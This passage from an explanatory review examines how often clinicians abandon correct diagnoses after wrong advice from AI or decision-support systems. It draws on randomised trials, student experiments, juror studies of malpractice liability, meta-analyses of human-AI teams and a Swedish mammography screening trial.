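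Rodman and Zwaan also object to judging language models by frameworks built for older tools. *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, a summary of their 2026 article, says that these models behave more like "cognitive partners" than fixed calculators, and that researchers should ask whether physician and model together reason better than a physician alone. Qazi and colleagues could not test this in their trial because both groups had access to GPT-4o. An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared physicians with and without a language model and found no significant improvement from having one.

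Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already tested whether the apparent source of advice matters. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told half the participants it came from an AI system and the other half it came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant received accurate advice on six cases and inaccurate advice on two.

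The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI. Yet the label made no significant difference to either group's diagnoses. Both groups did much worse with inaccurate advice, whichever label it carried.

| Response to the two cases with inaccurate advice | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis both times | 27.5% | 41.7% |
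| Correct diagnosis both times | 28.3% | 17.3% |

Some physicians in the first row would probably have made the same mistakes without advice, but the experiment can't show how many because it had no group working without it. The experiment also can't rule out a modest effect of the label, particularly among the internal and emergency medicine physicians, for whom the result was close to statistical significance.

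This is still good support for Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. The breast screening cohort is consistent with it. Second readers in that cohort saw a first opinion from either AI or a person, and they were better at overruling a wrong one when it came from AI. Neither study suggests that physicians defer to advice just because it comes from a machine.

But Gaube and colleagues varied only the label on the advice. Humans wrote the advice in both groups, so the study could not detect differences between a model's own advice and a colleague's. Such differences may affect how convincing the advice is. Khanna and colleagues point out that people often hesitate or hedge when they are unsure, which helps listeners judge how far to trust them, while a language model can produce equally fluent reasoning for right and wrong answers.

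The timing of the advice may differ as well. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians typically consult a colleague after reviewing a case themselves. Software can offer advice on every case from the start, so it could mislead physicians more often even if they are equally easy to mislead in both situations.

### Experiments that counted reversals

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) directly counts how often physicians abandoned correct answers after wrong advice, which Qazi and colleagues' trial did not. Forty-six physicians gave 736 answers without help and then answered again with advice from a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they abandoned their correct answer 35.4% of the time.

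The physicians' reversal rate is close to the rates for the GPs in Goddard's experiment and the pathologists in the lung trial. The agreement is partly luck, since the 95% confidence interval for the physicians' rate runs from about 22% to 49%. The physicians were also fairly selective. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time, compared with an estimated 38% for Goddard's GPs.

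Citations made the model's advice much more persuasive, whether it was right or wrong. The table shows how often physicians changed their answers after receiving advice with and without a supporting citation.

| Situation | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: abandoned the right answer | 8% | 65% |

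These figures compare different pieces of advice, so answers with citations may have been more convincing for other reasons. If the citations did cause the difference, physicians were relying on a poor guide to when they should defer to the model. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 matched or exceeded senior orthopaedic trainees on a 2024 examination, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented the source, even when its answer was correct and its reasoning otherwise sound.

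*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports an experiment that compared 1,680 diagnoses physicians made before and after receiving help from language models. The physicians corrected 435 wrong diagnoses and reversed none of the 808 correct ones.

That is surprisingly stable, because people sometimes change a correct answer without any bad advice. In the lung trial, pathologists abandoned 20 correct diagnoses that the AI agreed with. The orthopaedic result is hard to interpret without knowing how often the models' answers contradicted a correct diagnosis. If they rarely did, the physicians had few chances to be misled.

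### What medical students can tell us

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to three groups of 37. The students had finished their foundational courses but had not started their main hospital placements. They answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with no explanation, a correct AI explanation or a deliberately misleading one. The table uses figures from *Study*, Solan's (2026) news report on the trial.

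| Group | Correct answers | Wrong answers that matched the option promoted by the misleading explanation | Average confidence, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 21% | 25% | 1.42 |
| Correct explanation | 23% | 30% | 1.90 |
| Misleading explanation | 9% | 70% | 1.92 |

Misleading explanations significantly lowered students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. Both kinds of explanation made students more confident. Students in the misleading group were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so they could not have used their confidence to decide which answers to check.

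It is puzzling that correct explanations did not help. Students in the misleading group chose the promoted wrong option on about 64% of all questions, compared with about 20% in the group without explanations. If correct explanations had influenced students as strongly, those who received them would have answered far more than 23% of the questions correctly. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed to an answer less clearly. The trial is therefore strong evidence that a misleading argument can lead novices to a wrong answer, but weaker evidence that bad advice generally affects them more than good advice does.

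The students without explanations also scored about as well as they would have by guessing, if each question had five options. Most knew too little to test an argument well and had few correct answers to abandon. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, call the setting artificial and note that the students were unsupervised, unlike trainees who discuss a real case with a senior doctor.

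*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic exercise with 185 second-year students. After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, used a chatbot, and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy did not change, so the students apparently could not tell when its influence was harmful.

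A worse ranking is not necessarily a reversed diagnosis, and no comparison group reconsidered the case without the chatbot.

Student experiments can show what makes an argument persuasive, and they are directly relevant to training. They cannot provide a reversal rate for practising doctors, who have more knowledge to check the advice against. In a 2026 dermatology study described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians, whose accuracy held up. But doctors also start with more correct answers, so there are more for wrong advice to reverse. Among Khanna and colleagues' students, explanations of wrong advice lowered accuracy most, by 12.4 percentage points, in those who were competent but appropriately unsure.

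### How planted errors differ from a model's own

Planting errors changes which cases contain wrong advice. A model left to itself often fails on cases that physicians also get wrong. A planted error can add wrong advice to a case that the model had solved and the physician might well have solved alone, which creates an extra opportunity for the physician to reverse a correct diagnosis.

Cusacovich and colleagues studied consultations with simulated patients in which all of the AI's errors arose naturally. Doctors also made many of these errors when they could not see the AI's suggestions. The system used GPT-4o and an associated smaller model, and its leading suggestion was wrong in 98 of 260 consultations.

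Doctors did 7.7 percentage points worse with the AI on the easiest quarter of cases and 43.9 points better on the hardest quarter. Cusacovich and colleagues classified the cases by how well doctors had done without the AI, so chance probably exaggerated both differences. The pattern still makes sense, because doctors have more correct answers to lose on easy cases.

Planted errors may also be easier or harder to recognise than natural ones. Qazi and colleagues designed theirs so that a trained doctor could catch them, so their estimate might be too low for errors that take specialist knowledge to recognise. Teng and colleagues used explanations that led to an entirely wrong conclusion. A real model's answer may instead be partly right or mention the correct disease further down a list, which might make it easier for a physician to recover.

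Planted errors do resemble current models' mistakes in their confident tone. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro outperformed trainee radiologists. Accuracy had risen quickly, but the models were still poor at indicating when they might be wrong, and many open-weight and medical models gave wrong answers with medium to high confidence.

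The frequency of planted errors is much less realistic. Half of the cases in Qazi and colleagues' treatment group came with wrong advice. Their follow-up trial of warning signals, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used the newer ChatGPT-5.1 but again planted errors in three of six cases. As with Goddard's prescribing experiment, the losses per case would probably be much smaller with a system that was rarely wrong.

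These experiments used written cases, stored images or simulated patients. In a clinic, a physician can order another test, watch how the illness develops or ask a colleague, and may correct a mistaken diagnosis before it causes harm. But the physician may be busier than a volunteer with 75 minutes for six cases. The reversal rate in an ordinary clinic could therefore be higher or lower than in these experiments.

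## Why do clinicians abandon a correct answer?

Some reversals result from a sensible decision. A clinician who disagrees with a system often can't tell which of them is right. If the system has the better record, accepting its answer will usually be correct but will sometimes mean giving up a correct diagnosis.

### When deferring is the better policy

Suppose a clinician and a decision support system both answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a brain scan shows bleeding. The clinician is right 80% of the time and the system 90%. Their errors are independent, so the system is wrong equally often whether the clinician is right or wrong. In 100 cases, their answers would compare as follows.

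| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 72 | 8 |
| Clinician wrong | 18 | 2 |

They disagree in 26 cases, and the clinician is right in only eight of those, or 31%. If c is the clinician's accuracy and a is the system's, the general formula is:

chance that the clinician is right after a disagreement = c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]

A clinician who always deferred to the system would be right in 90 of 100 cases instead of 80, because deferring would correct a wrong answer in 18 cases and reverse a correct one in 8. The clinician's reversal rate per opportunity would be 100%, the worst possible score, but someone who knew only the two accuracy figures couldn't choose a more accurate policy. A reversal alone therefore doesn't prove that the clinician's thinking was biased.

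Clinicians usually know more than their average accuracy, because some cases seem clearer than others. Suppose a clinician is 95% likely to be right in half of the cases and 65% likely in the other half, which still averages 80%. The best policy is to keep their own answer in the clear cases, where they are more reliable than the system, and defer to the system in the others. Accuracy then rises to 92.5%, and reversals fall from 8% of cases to about 3%. The benefit depends on how well the clinician's confidence identifies the clear cases.

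Clinicians and systems often fail on the same cases, which can strengthen the argument for deferring to the system. In the lung pathology trial, the unaided pathologist was right in only 4% of the cases where exactly one of the two was right. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 10%.

Deferring to the software can also be more accurate without being safer. If a radiologist suspects a cancer that the software has not marked, even a 31% chance that the radiologist is right would normally justify another test.

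To establish biased thinking, a study must show not only that the clinician reversed a correct diagnosis but also that they failed to use information about the case that showed the advice was wrong. A general practitioner who sees clear P waves on a tracing has evidence about that patient that should outweigh the machine's average record. If the tracing is faint and the P waves are doubtful, trusting the machine may be reasonable, but a count of reversals would not distinguish this case from the first.

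### Trust, confidence and experience

To defer sensibly, a clinician has to judge both the system's reliability and their own. Psychologists study these judgements as trust and self-confidence. One idea from the early 1990s is that people rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. Goddard tested this idea with the 26 GPs in the prescribing experiment.

GPs who said they generally trusted decision support changed their prescriptions no more often than the others. But the 18 who trusted the system in the experiment changed more prescriptions than the eight who distrusted it. They also made more harmful changes, though that difference was not statistically significant. Goddard asked about trust in this system only after the GPs had finished, so their answers may partly reflect how many of its suggestions they had accepted.

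Distrust did not prevent over-reliance either. Four GPs called the advice unreliable, yet each changed two to four prescriptions, and two replaced at least one correct prescription with a wrong one.

Self-confidence also mattered, since the GPs had been less sure of the prescriptions they changed. Deferring more when they were less sure would be sensible if those answers were also more often wrong. Goddard found no sign of a trade-off between trust and confidence, but 26 participants are too few to rule one out.

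More experienced GPs changed their prescriptions less often, and the correlation was fairly strong (−0.61). But years of experience had no significant correlation with accuracy, either before or after the advice, and the more experienced GPs did not report more confidence in their prescriptions. They seem to have been less willing to change their answers in general, without being better at recognising which answers needed changing. Since the advice was more accurate than the GPs, this reluctance would have prevented more corrections than errors. In the mammography experiment, by contrast, experience did help radiologists resist wrong advice.

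Another possible cause is anchoring, in which people start from the first figure or idea they encounter and adjust too little. A radiologist who sees "no bleed" before looking at a scan may interpret an ambiguous patch to fit that finding. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 review, describes a related problem, confirmation bias, in which clinicians give too much weight to evidence for the diagnosis they already have in mind and ignore evidence against it. It also notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine labels a case normal.

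Most experiments that count reversals are poorly suited to testing whether participants anchor on the advice, because participants give their own answer before seeing it. Adjusting an estimate towards the system's is also weak evidence of anchoring. Pathologists in the tumour-cell experiment moved about halfway to the AI's figure on average, as a careful person would with two equally good estimates.

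### The effort of checking

Checking the advice can take as much work as doing the task without it. To check a printed diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a doctor has to read the tracing, which is the work the printout was supposed to save. According to *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, accepting a system's output at face value is often the easiest option.

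In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a review of the research, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias in people doing a single task, although researchers who study how people work with machines had usually thought it arose only when someone was doing several tasks at once. In single tasks, the bias typically appeared when people were making a diagnosis rather than monitoring a display and when the advice was complicated to verify. Lyell and Coiera concluded that the bias is associated with cognitive load, the amount a person has to hold in mind and work out, whether that load comes from one hard task or several easy ones. The evidence was limited because few of the studies reported a statistical comparison with people who had no automated advice.

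Lyell and other colleagues then tested the idea in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees to prescribe for nine simulated patients. Each patient had a list of three or eight drugs to order. One drug on every list was dangerous for that patient, and the students were supposed to leave it out. The errors ranged in severity from significant to potentially lethal.

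In three of the nine cases the software gave no alerts. In another three it correctly warned about the dangerous drug. In the last three it failed to mention the dangerous drug and warned about a safe one instead. The table shows how often students made each kind of mistake.

| Alerts | Prescribed the dangerous drug | Left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
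| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students didn't record a decision before seeing an alert, so their reversal rate can only be estimated. They prescribed the safe drug 92.6% of the time without alerts and 35.7% of the time after a false alert, which suggests that false alerts led them to get wrong about 61% of the decisions they would otherwise have got right. That is well above the rate of about a third in several experiments with qualified clinicians.

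Lack of information can't explain these mistakes. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong, that they should always check them against a drug reference, and that they should believe the reference if the two disagreed. Students could open the reference directly from the alert. This experiment comes much closer to proving biased thinking than Goddard's, in which the GPs saw a recommendation without reasons and could not reread the case.

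Some of the students' deference was still understandable. The researchers had told them that early testing showed the alerts to be "highly accurate", although the alerts were wrong in half of the cases that had them. Leaving out a drug can also look like the cautious choice after a warning, and skipping the check would harm nobody.

The rise in dangerous prescriptions has two possible explanations. The students may have taken the lack of an alert to mean that the dangerous drug was safe. Or, because the same cases contained a false alert about another drug, they may have thought the software had found the problem and stopped looking for one. The experiment didn't include cases in which the software gave no alerts at all, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

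It also did not support the idea that a heavier workload increases over-reliance. The researchers made some cases more complicated, with 17 pieces of information instead of six, and interrupted the students during others to make them calculate a dose. Neither change significantly affected how often students followed incorrect alerts. The extra information may not have made the task much harder, because without alerts the students missed 48.3% of the dangerous drugs in the complicated cases and 45.8% in the simple ones. After an interruption, students could see where they had stopped because their half-finished orders were still on the screen.

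*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes people as least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has generally been reliable and they are doing several tasks at once at the end of a shift. A pathology experiment with a ten-second countdown also found slightly greater reliance on the AI under time pressure. Workload probably matters, but the medical experiments have not measured its effect well.

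Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that people spent a smaller share of their time viewing information that could verify a prescription when they had decision support than when they had none. When the decision support was incorrect, less checking was associated with more prescribing errors. This association may exist partly because careless people both check less and make more mistakes.

Yet some people do check and still follow the wrong advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites earlier experiments outside medicine in which some participants opened all the information they needed to recognise an error but accepted it anyway. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". The eye-tracking results from Taib and colleagues' mammogram test are compatible with it, since readers looked at the missed cancers almost as much with AI as without it. If this is common, making the evidence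 quicker to find will prevent only some reversals.

### Physicians who kept following a wrong classification

An experimenter can establish that someone ignored evidence only by controlling what evidence they see. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) controlled the evidence in two experiments with 223 physicians recruited through an online survey platform.

Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups. After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

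In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating for both groups was 50. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| Experiment | Label | Patients given the drug | Average effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (105 physicians) | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| First (105 physicians) | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
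| Second (118 physicians) | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second (118 physicians) | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels in both experiments and still believed in them after seeing 60 outcomes. In the second, they also concluded that an ineffective drug worked.

Vinas and colleagues suggest that people may accept the AI's classification at first and then use the drug mainly where they expect it to work, which biases the evidence they collect. In the first experiment, this could make the false labels look true. At the rates in the table, about 65% of the "high sensitivity" patients would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the others, only because the "high sensitivity" group received the drug more often. A physician would have had to compare the treated patients in each group to notice that the labels made no difference.

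That comparison would have been fairly noisy, because a typical physician in the first experiment treated only about 27 patients who had one label and 17 who had the other. In groups this small, chance alone can easily separate two recovery rates by ten percentage points or more. A physician with good reason to trust the AI could therefore have seen the results and still believed that the labels meant something. The physicians' average rating of the drug for "low sensitivity" patients was also almost exactly right. Their mistake in this experiment was to overrate the drug for the patients the AI had favoured.

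The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse, because patients recovered equally often with and without the drug. In the "low sensitivity" group, a typical physician would have seen about 11 treated and 19 untreated patients, with roughly 70% of each recovering. That is enough to cast serious doubt on the claim that the drug works moderately well. The ratings for "high sensitivity" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which suggests that many physicians judged the drug by how often treated patients recovered and neglected the untreated ones. This would explain why they thought a useless drug worked, but not why they rated it about 20 points lower for "low sensitivity" patients.

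In the first experiment, physicians' general attitude to AI did not predict how often they gave the drug, and neither did how reliable they thought the system was. In Goddard's study, however, GPs who trusted the system changed more prescriptions. Both studies relied on self-reported trust, which may be a poor guide to behaviour.

These experiments are good evidence that physicians can fail to learn from outcomes that contradict a classification. They are weaker evidence that AI influences physicians more than other sources would, because no group saw the same labels from a human expert. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern earlier in internet volunteers, which suggests that neither medical training nor the way the researchers presented the classification made much difference.

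The physicians also had no correct diagnosis to abandon. They knew nothing about the disease, had no other information about the patients, and did not know whether anyone had tested the AI. Vinas and colleagues accept that it could be reasonable to defer to the system in these circumstances, and that their results can't fully distinguish such deference from bias. But they argue that the physicians should at least have adjusted their ratings of the drug after seeing who recovered.

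### The legal risk of disagreeing with AI

A clinician can also abandon an answer they still believe. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) reports on research suggesting that doctors who overrule an AI system and turn out to be wrong are more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the main study, published in June 2025 by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the story, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality,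 and whether the jurors learned the AI's error rate.

The table gives the share of jurors who sided with the plaintiff in four of these versions. It combines Bettelheim's figures with those in 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

| What the jurors learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 64–65% |
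| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 64–65% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |

Agreeing with a mistaken AI gave the radiologist no significant protection compared with not using AI. But once a radiologist has an AI result, the choice is whether to agree with it. In the brain bleed case, 73% of jurors sided against a radiologist who was wrong after the AI had been right, compared with 50% when both were wrong. Jurors were more lenient when they learned the AI's error rate. Bernstein thinks people otherwise tend to assume AI gets everything right.

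This gives radiologists a reason to act on an AI warning that they think is false. Suppose a radiologist is 95% sure that a marked spot is harmless. Dismissing the mark carries a small risk of a lawsuit that the AI's output would make harder to defend, while ordering another scan has little downside for the radiologist. Researchers may count the scan as a reversal, even though the radiologist never changed their mind about the spot. Bernstein worries that this incentive will lead to more defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves and patients bear the anxiety and the cost.

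The study's participants received far less detail than real jurors would, according to 2 Minute Medicine. The cases also covered only radiologists who missed something. None involved a radiologist who correctly dismissed a mark, or one who reached the right diagnosis and dropped it because the AI disagreed. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* also points out that most malpractice cases settle out of court, although lawyers presumably consider what a jury would do when they negotiate.

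The legal risk of disagreeing with the AI also depends on how the radiologist worked. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a second experiment by the same group, in which 282 participants judged the same brain bleed case. The AI correctly flagged the scan in both versions. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the plaintiff. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result, 74 of 140 (53%) did. The experiment doesn't establish whether participants cared about the second reading or about the radiologist having formed an independent opinion first.

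In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories. In every story, an AI recommended standard or non-standard treatment, and a physician accepted or rejected the advice and harmed the patient. Legal scholars had argued that malpractice law would discourage physicians from following non-standard AI recommendations, because courts tend to favour standard treatment.

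Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor gave her either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups the results by the dose the patient received.

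| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Non-standard dose, AI agreed | Non-standard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Americans, German physicians and other German adults all rated the same treatment as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. Among Americans, the AI's recommendation raised ratings by about 0.4 points for either dose. Among German physicians, it made a significant difference only for the non-standard dose, and among other German adults only for the standard one. The German physicians' ratings matter most here because these physicians resemble the experts who advise German courts. They judged a non-standard dose that the AI had recommended to be as reasonable as a standard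 one.

These differences are modest and come from a single scenario about one drug. A reasonableness rating also differs from a verdict. Tacconelli and colleagues recruited the physicians from four university hospitals, and few may have had a court expert's experience.

None of these studies tested whether legal risk makes clinicians change their answers. Tacconelli and colleagues think that doctors don't base their decisions mechanically on their expected liability, but that it may influence them indirectly through hospital policies and insurers. American doctors are concerned about liability, and Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for new laws to shield clinicians from it when AI products harm patients.

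Legal risk also explains some reversals better than others. A radiologist has good reason to accept a false alarm, because a needless scan is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed cancer. The same risk should make a radiologist reluctant to dismiss a suspected cancer just because the software has not marked it. But the readers in Taib and colleagues' mammogram test detected far fewer of the unmarked cancers when they used the AI, so fear of lawsuits is unlikely to have caused the drop.

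## Do the errors prevented outnumber the errors introduced?

In most experiments that counted both, clinicians given computer advice corrected wrong diagnoses more often than they reversed correct ones. For each correct diagnosis they lost, Friedman and colleagues' participants gained about two, and the pathologists in the lung trial gained about 40. But in the tumour-cell experiment, reversals slightly outnumbered corrections. Even when clinicians do better with a system than without it, they can still do worse than the system would alone. Some authors therefore argue that human supervision is becoming a source of error.

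### Six experiments with a first answer on record

Cabitza and colleagues pooled six of their own experiments, in which more than 300 medical professionals gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final diagnosis. The participants assessed knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, ECGs or one of three kinds of endoscopic examination. In five of the six, the AI was right about 80% of the time.

Average accuracy rose in every experiment, by between 1 percentage point (knee MRI) and 9 points (spinal X-rays, which only seven specialists read). The average gain is 2 points in the paper's abstract but 3.5 in its results section, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 5.1.

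When the AI contradicted a participant's first diagnosis, the participant switched to the AI's diagnosis 28% of the time. The paper gives two slightly different sets of scores for over-reliance and under-reliance. Converted into rates, both sets imply that participants gave up a correct diagnosis in about one in six cases where the AI wrongly contradicted it, and kept a wrong diagnosis in about two-thirds of cases where the AI was right.

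The AI contradicted the first diagnosis in 27% of cases. At these rates, 100 cases would include about six corrections, one or two reversals of correct diagnoses, and 11 cases in which the participant kept a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice. These are rough estimates from averages, but they fit the reported gain in accuracy fairly well.

These figures support Cabitza and colleagues' conclusion that under-reliance is more common and more damaging than over-reliance. Their claim that automation bias is negligible is harder to accept if clinicians abandon one in six of the correct diagnoses that the AI contradicts.

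### Comparing the pair with the person and with the system

*Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) pools five randomised trials with 12,657 participants in total. AI support improved diagnostic accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The effect was no longer significant when the researchers left out the trial with the largest effect.

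This evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of participants, because at least 11,939 of them were patients, not clinicians. The trial results are also inconsistent with the overall average effect of 0.18. The four imaging trials average 0.38, and the fifth trial, with an effect of 0.02, had 58 physicians, which should be too few to pull the overall average down that far.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a much larger analysis that covers many kinds of work besides medicine. It combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

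The result depended on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people did, the pair outperformed both, scoring 0.46 standard deviations above the people alone. When the AI did, the pair scored 0.54 below the AI alone but still 0.74 above the people alone. Writers summarizing the second finding sometimes omit this gain and say only that collaboration made things worse.

One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns. People identified birds in photographs and detected fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time. They were right about 81% of the birds on their own and 90% with the AI, so the combination was more accurate than either alone. With the reviews, the AI raised their accuracy from 55% to 69%, but they would have reached 73% by accepting all of its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task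 are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their work in October 2026 to cover generative AI, including language models. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they found a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a shortfall of 0.35 against the better of people alone or AI alone. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the data from 420 papers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. The shortfall is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons because few experiments tested the AI alone.

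### What trials of language models have found

In 2024, a trial by Goh and colleagues found no clear evidence that GPT-4 improved physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Fifty American physicians had up to an hour to work through six cases, and half of the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The median reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial ruled out a large benefit but not a modest one.

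GPT-4 alone scored 92%, based on just three runs through the six cases. The researchers had refined their instructions to the model and gave it the full text of each case, whereas the physicians wrote their own questions. The physicians therefore didn't necessarily see answers that good and reject many of them.

Newer trials have mostly found clear gains. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, asked 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, to list up to three diagnoses for difficult cases. They also summarise a trial by Everett and colleagues, in which clinicians and an AI each assessed the case and the AI then compared the two assessments. The table shows the main results of the three trials, which used different scoring methods.

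| Trial | Clinicians without the model | Clinicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% in two versions | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

Physicians also did better with AI in two further trials. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, physicians in a lower-middle-income country scored 71.4% with a language model after training in how to use it, and 42.6% without the model. In Cusacovich and colleagues' simulated consultations, family doctors included a correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of cases with AI and 62.3% without it. Unlike the physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial, the comparison groups in the nephrology trial and the simulated consultations had no other reference sources, so any good reference may have provided part of the gain.

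In the nephrology trial, participants corrected their answer in 85 of the 178 cases where they were initially wrong and GPT-5 was right. Only one of 69 correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion.

One reversal in 69 is 1.5%, but the 69 appear to be all the answers that were right at first, including those GPT-5 agreed with, so this is not the reversal rate when GPT-5 disagreed with a right answer. As in Friedman and colleagues' experiment, moving the right disease down the list did not count as a reversal. Even so, the 85 corrections far outnumber the one reversal.

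The AI group started at 25.4%, well below the 37.2% of the group that worked without AI, perhaps because participants who expected advice put less effort into their first answers. If so, some of the 85 corrections fixed mistakes that the participants would not have made alone. The 20-point difference between the groups is therefore a better estimate of the benefit than the 32-point rise within the AI group.

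### Evidence from patient care

The largest randomised test in patient care is MASAI, a Swedish mammography screening trial with about 106,000 women. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group. In the other group, AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists based on its risk score and marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. This reduced the number of readings by 44%.

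*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a woman has had a normal screening result and before her next round, or within two years of her last one. The table also includes the detection rates from an earlier analysis of the trial, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*

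| Measure | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly aimed to show that AI did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so the trial narrowly met this aim but did not establish that AI lowered the rate. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

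MASAI is strong evidence about the overall balance of benefit and harm. But like other comparisons of separate groups, it can't be used to count the correct readings the AI reversed. If the AI had led radiologists to dismiss 10 cancers and helped them find 80 others, the totals would be the same as if it had introduced no errors and helped them find 70.

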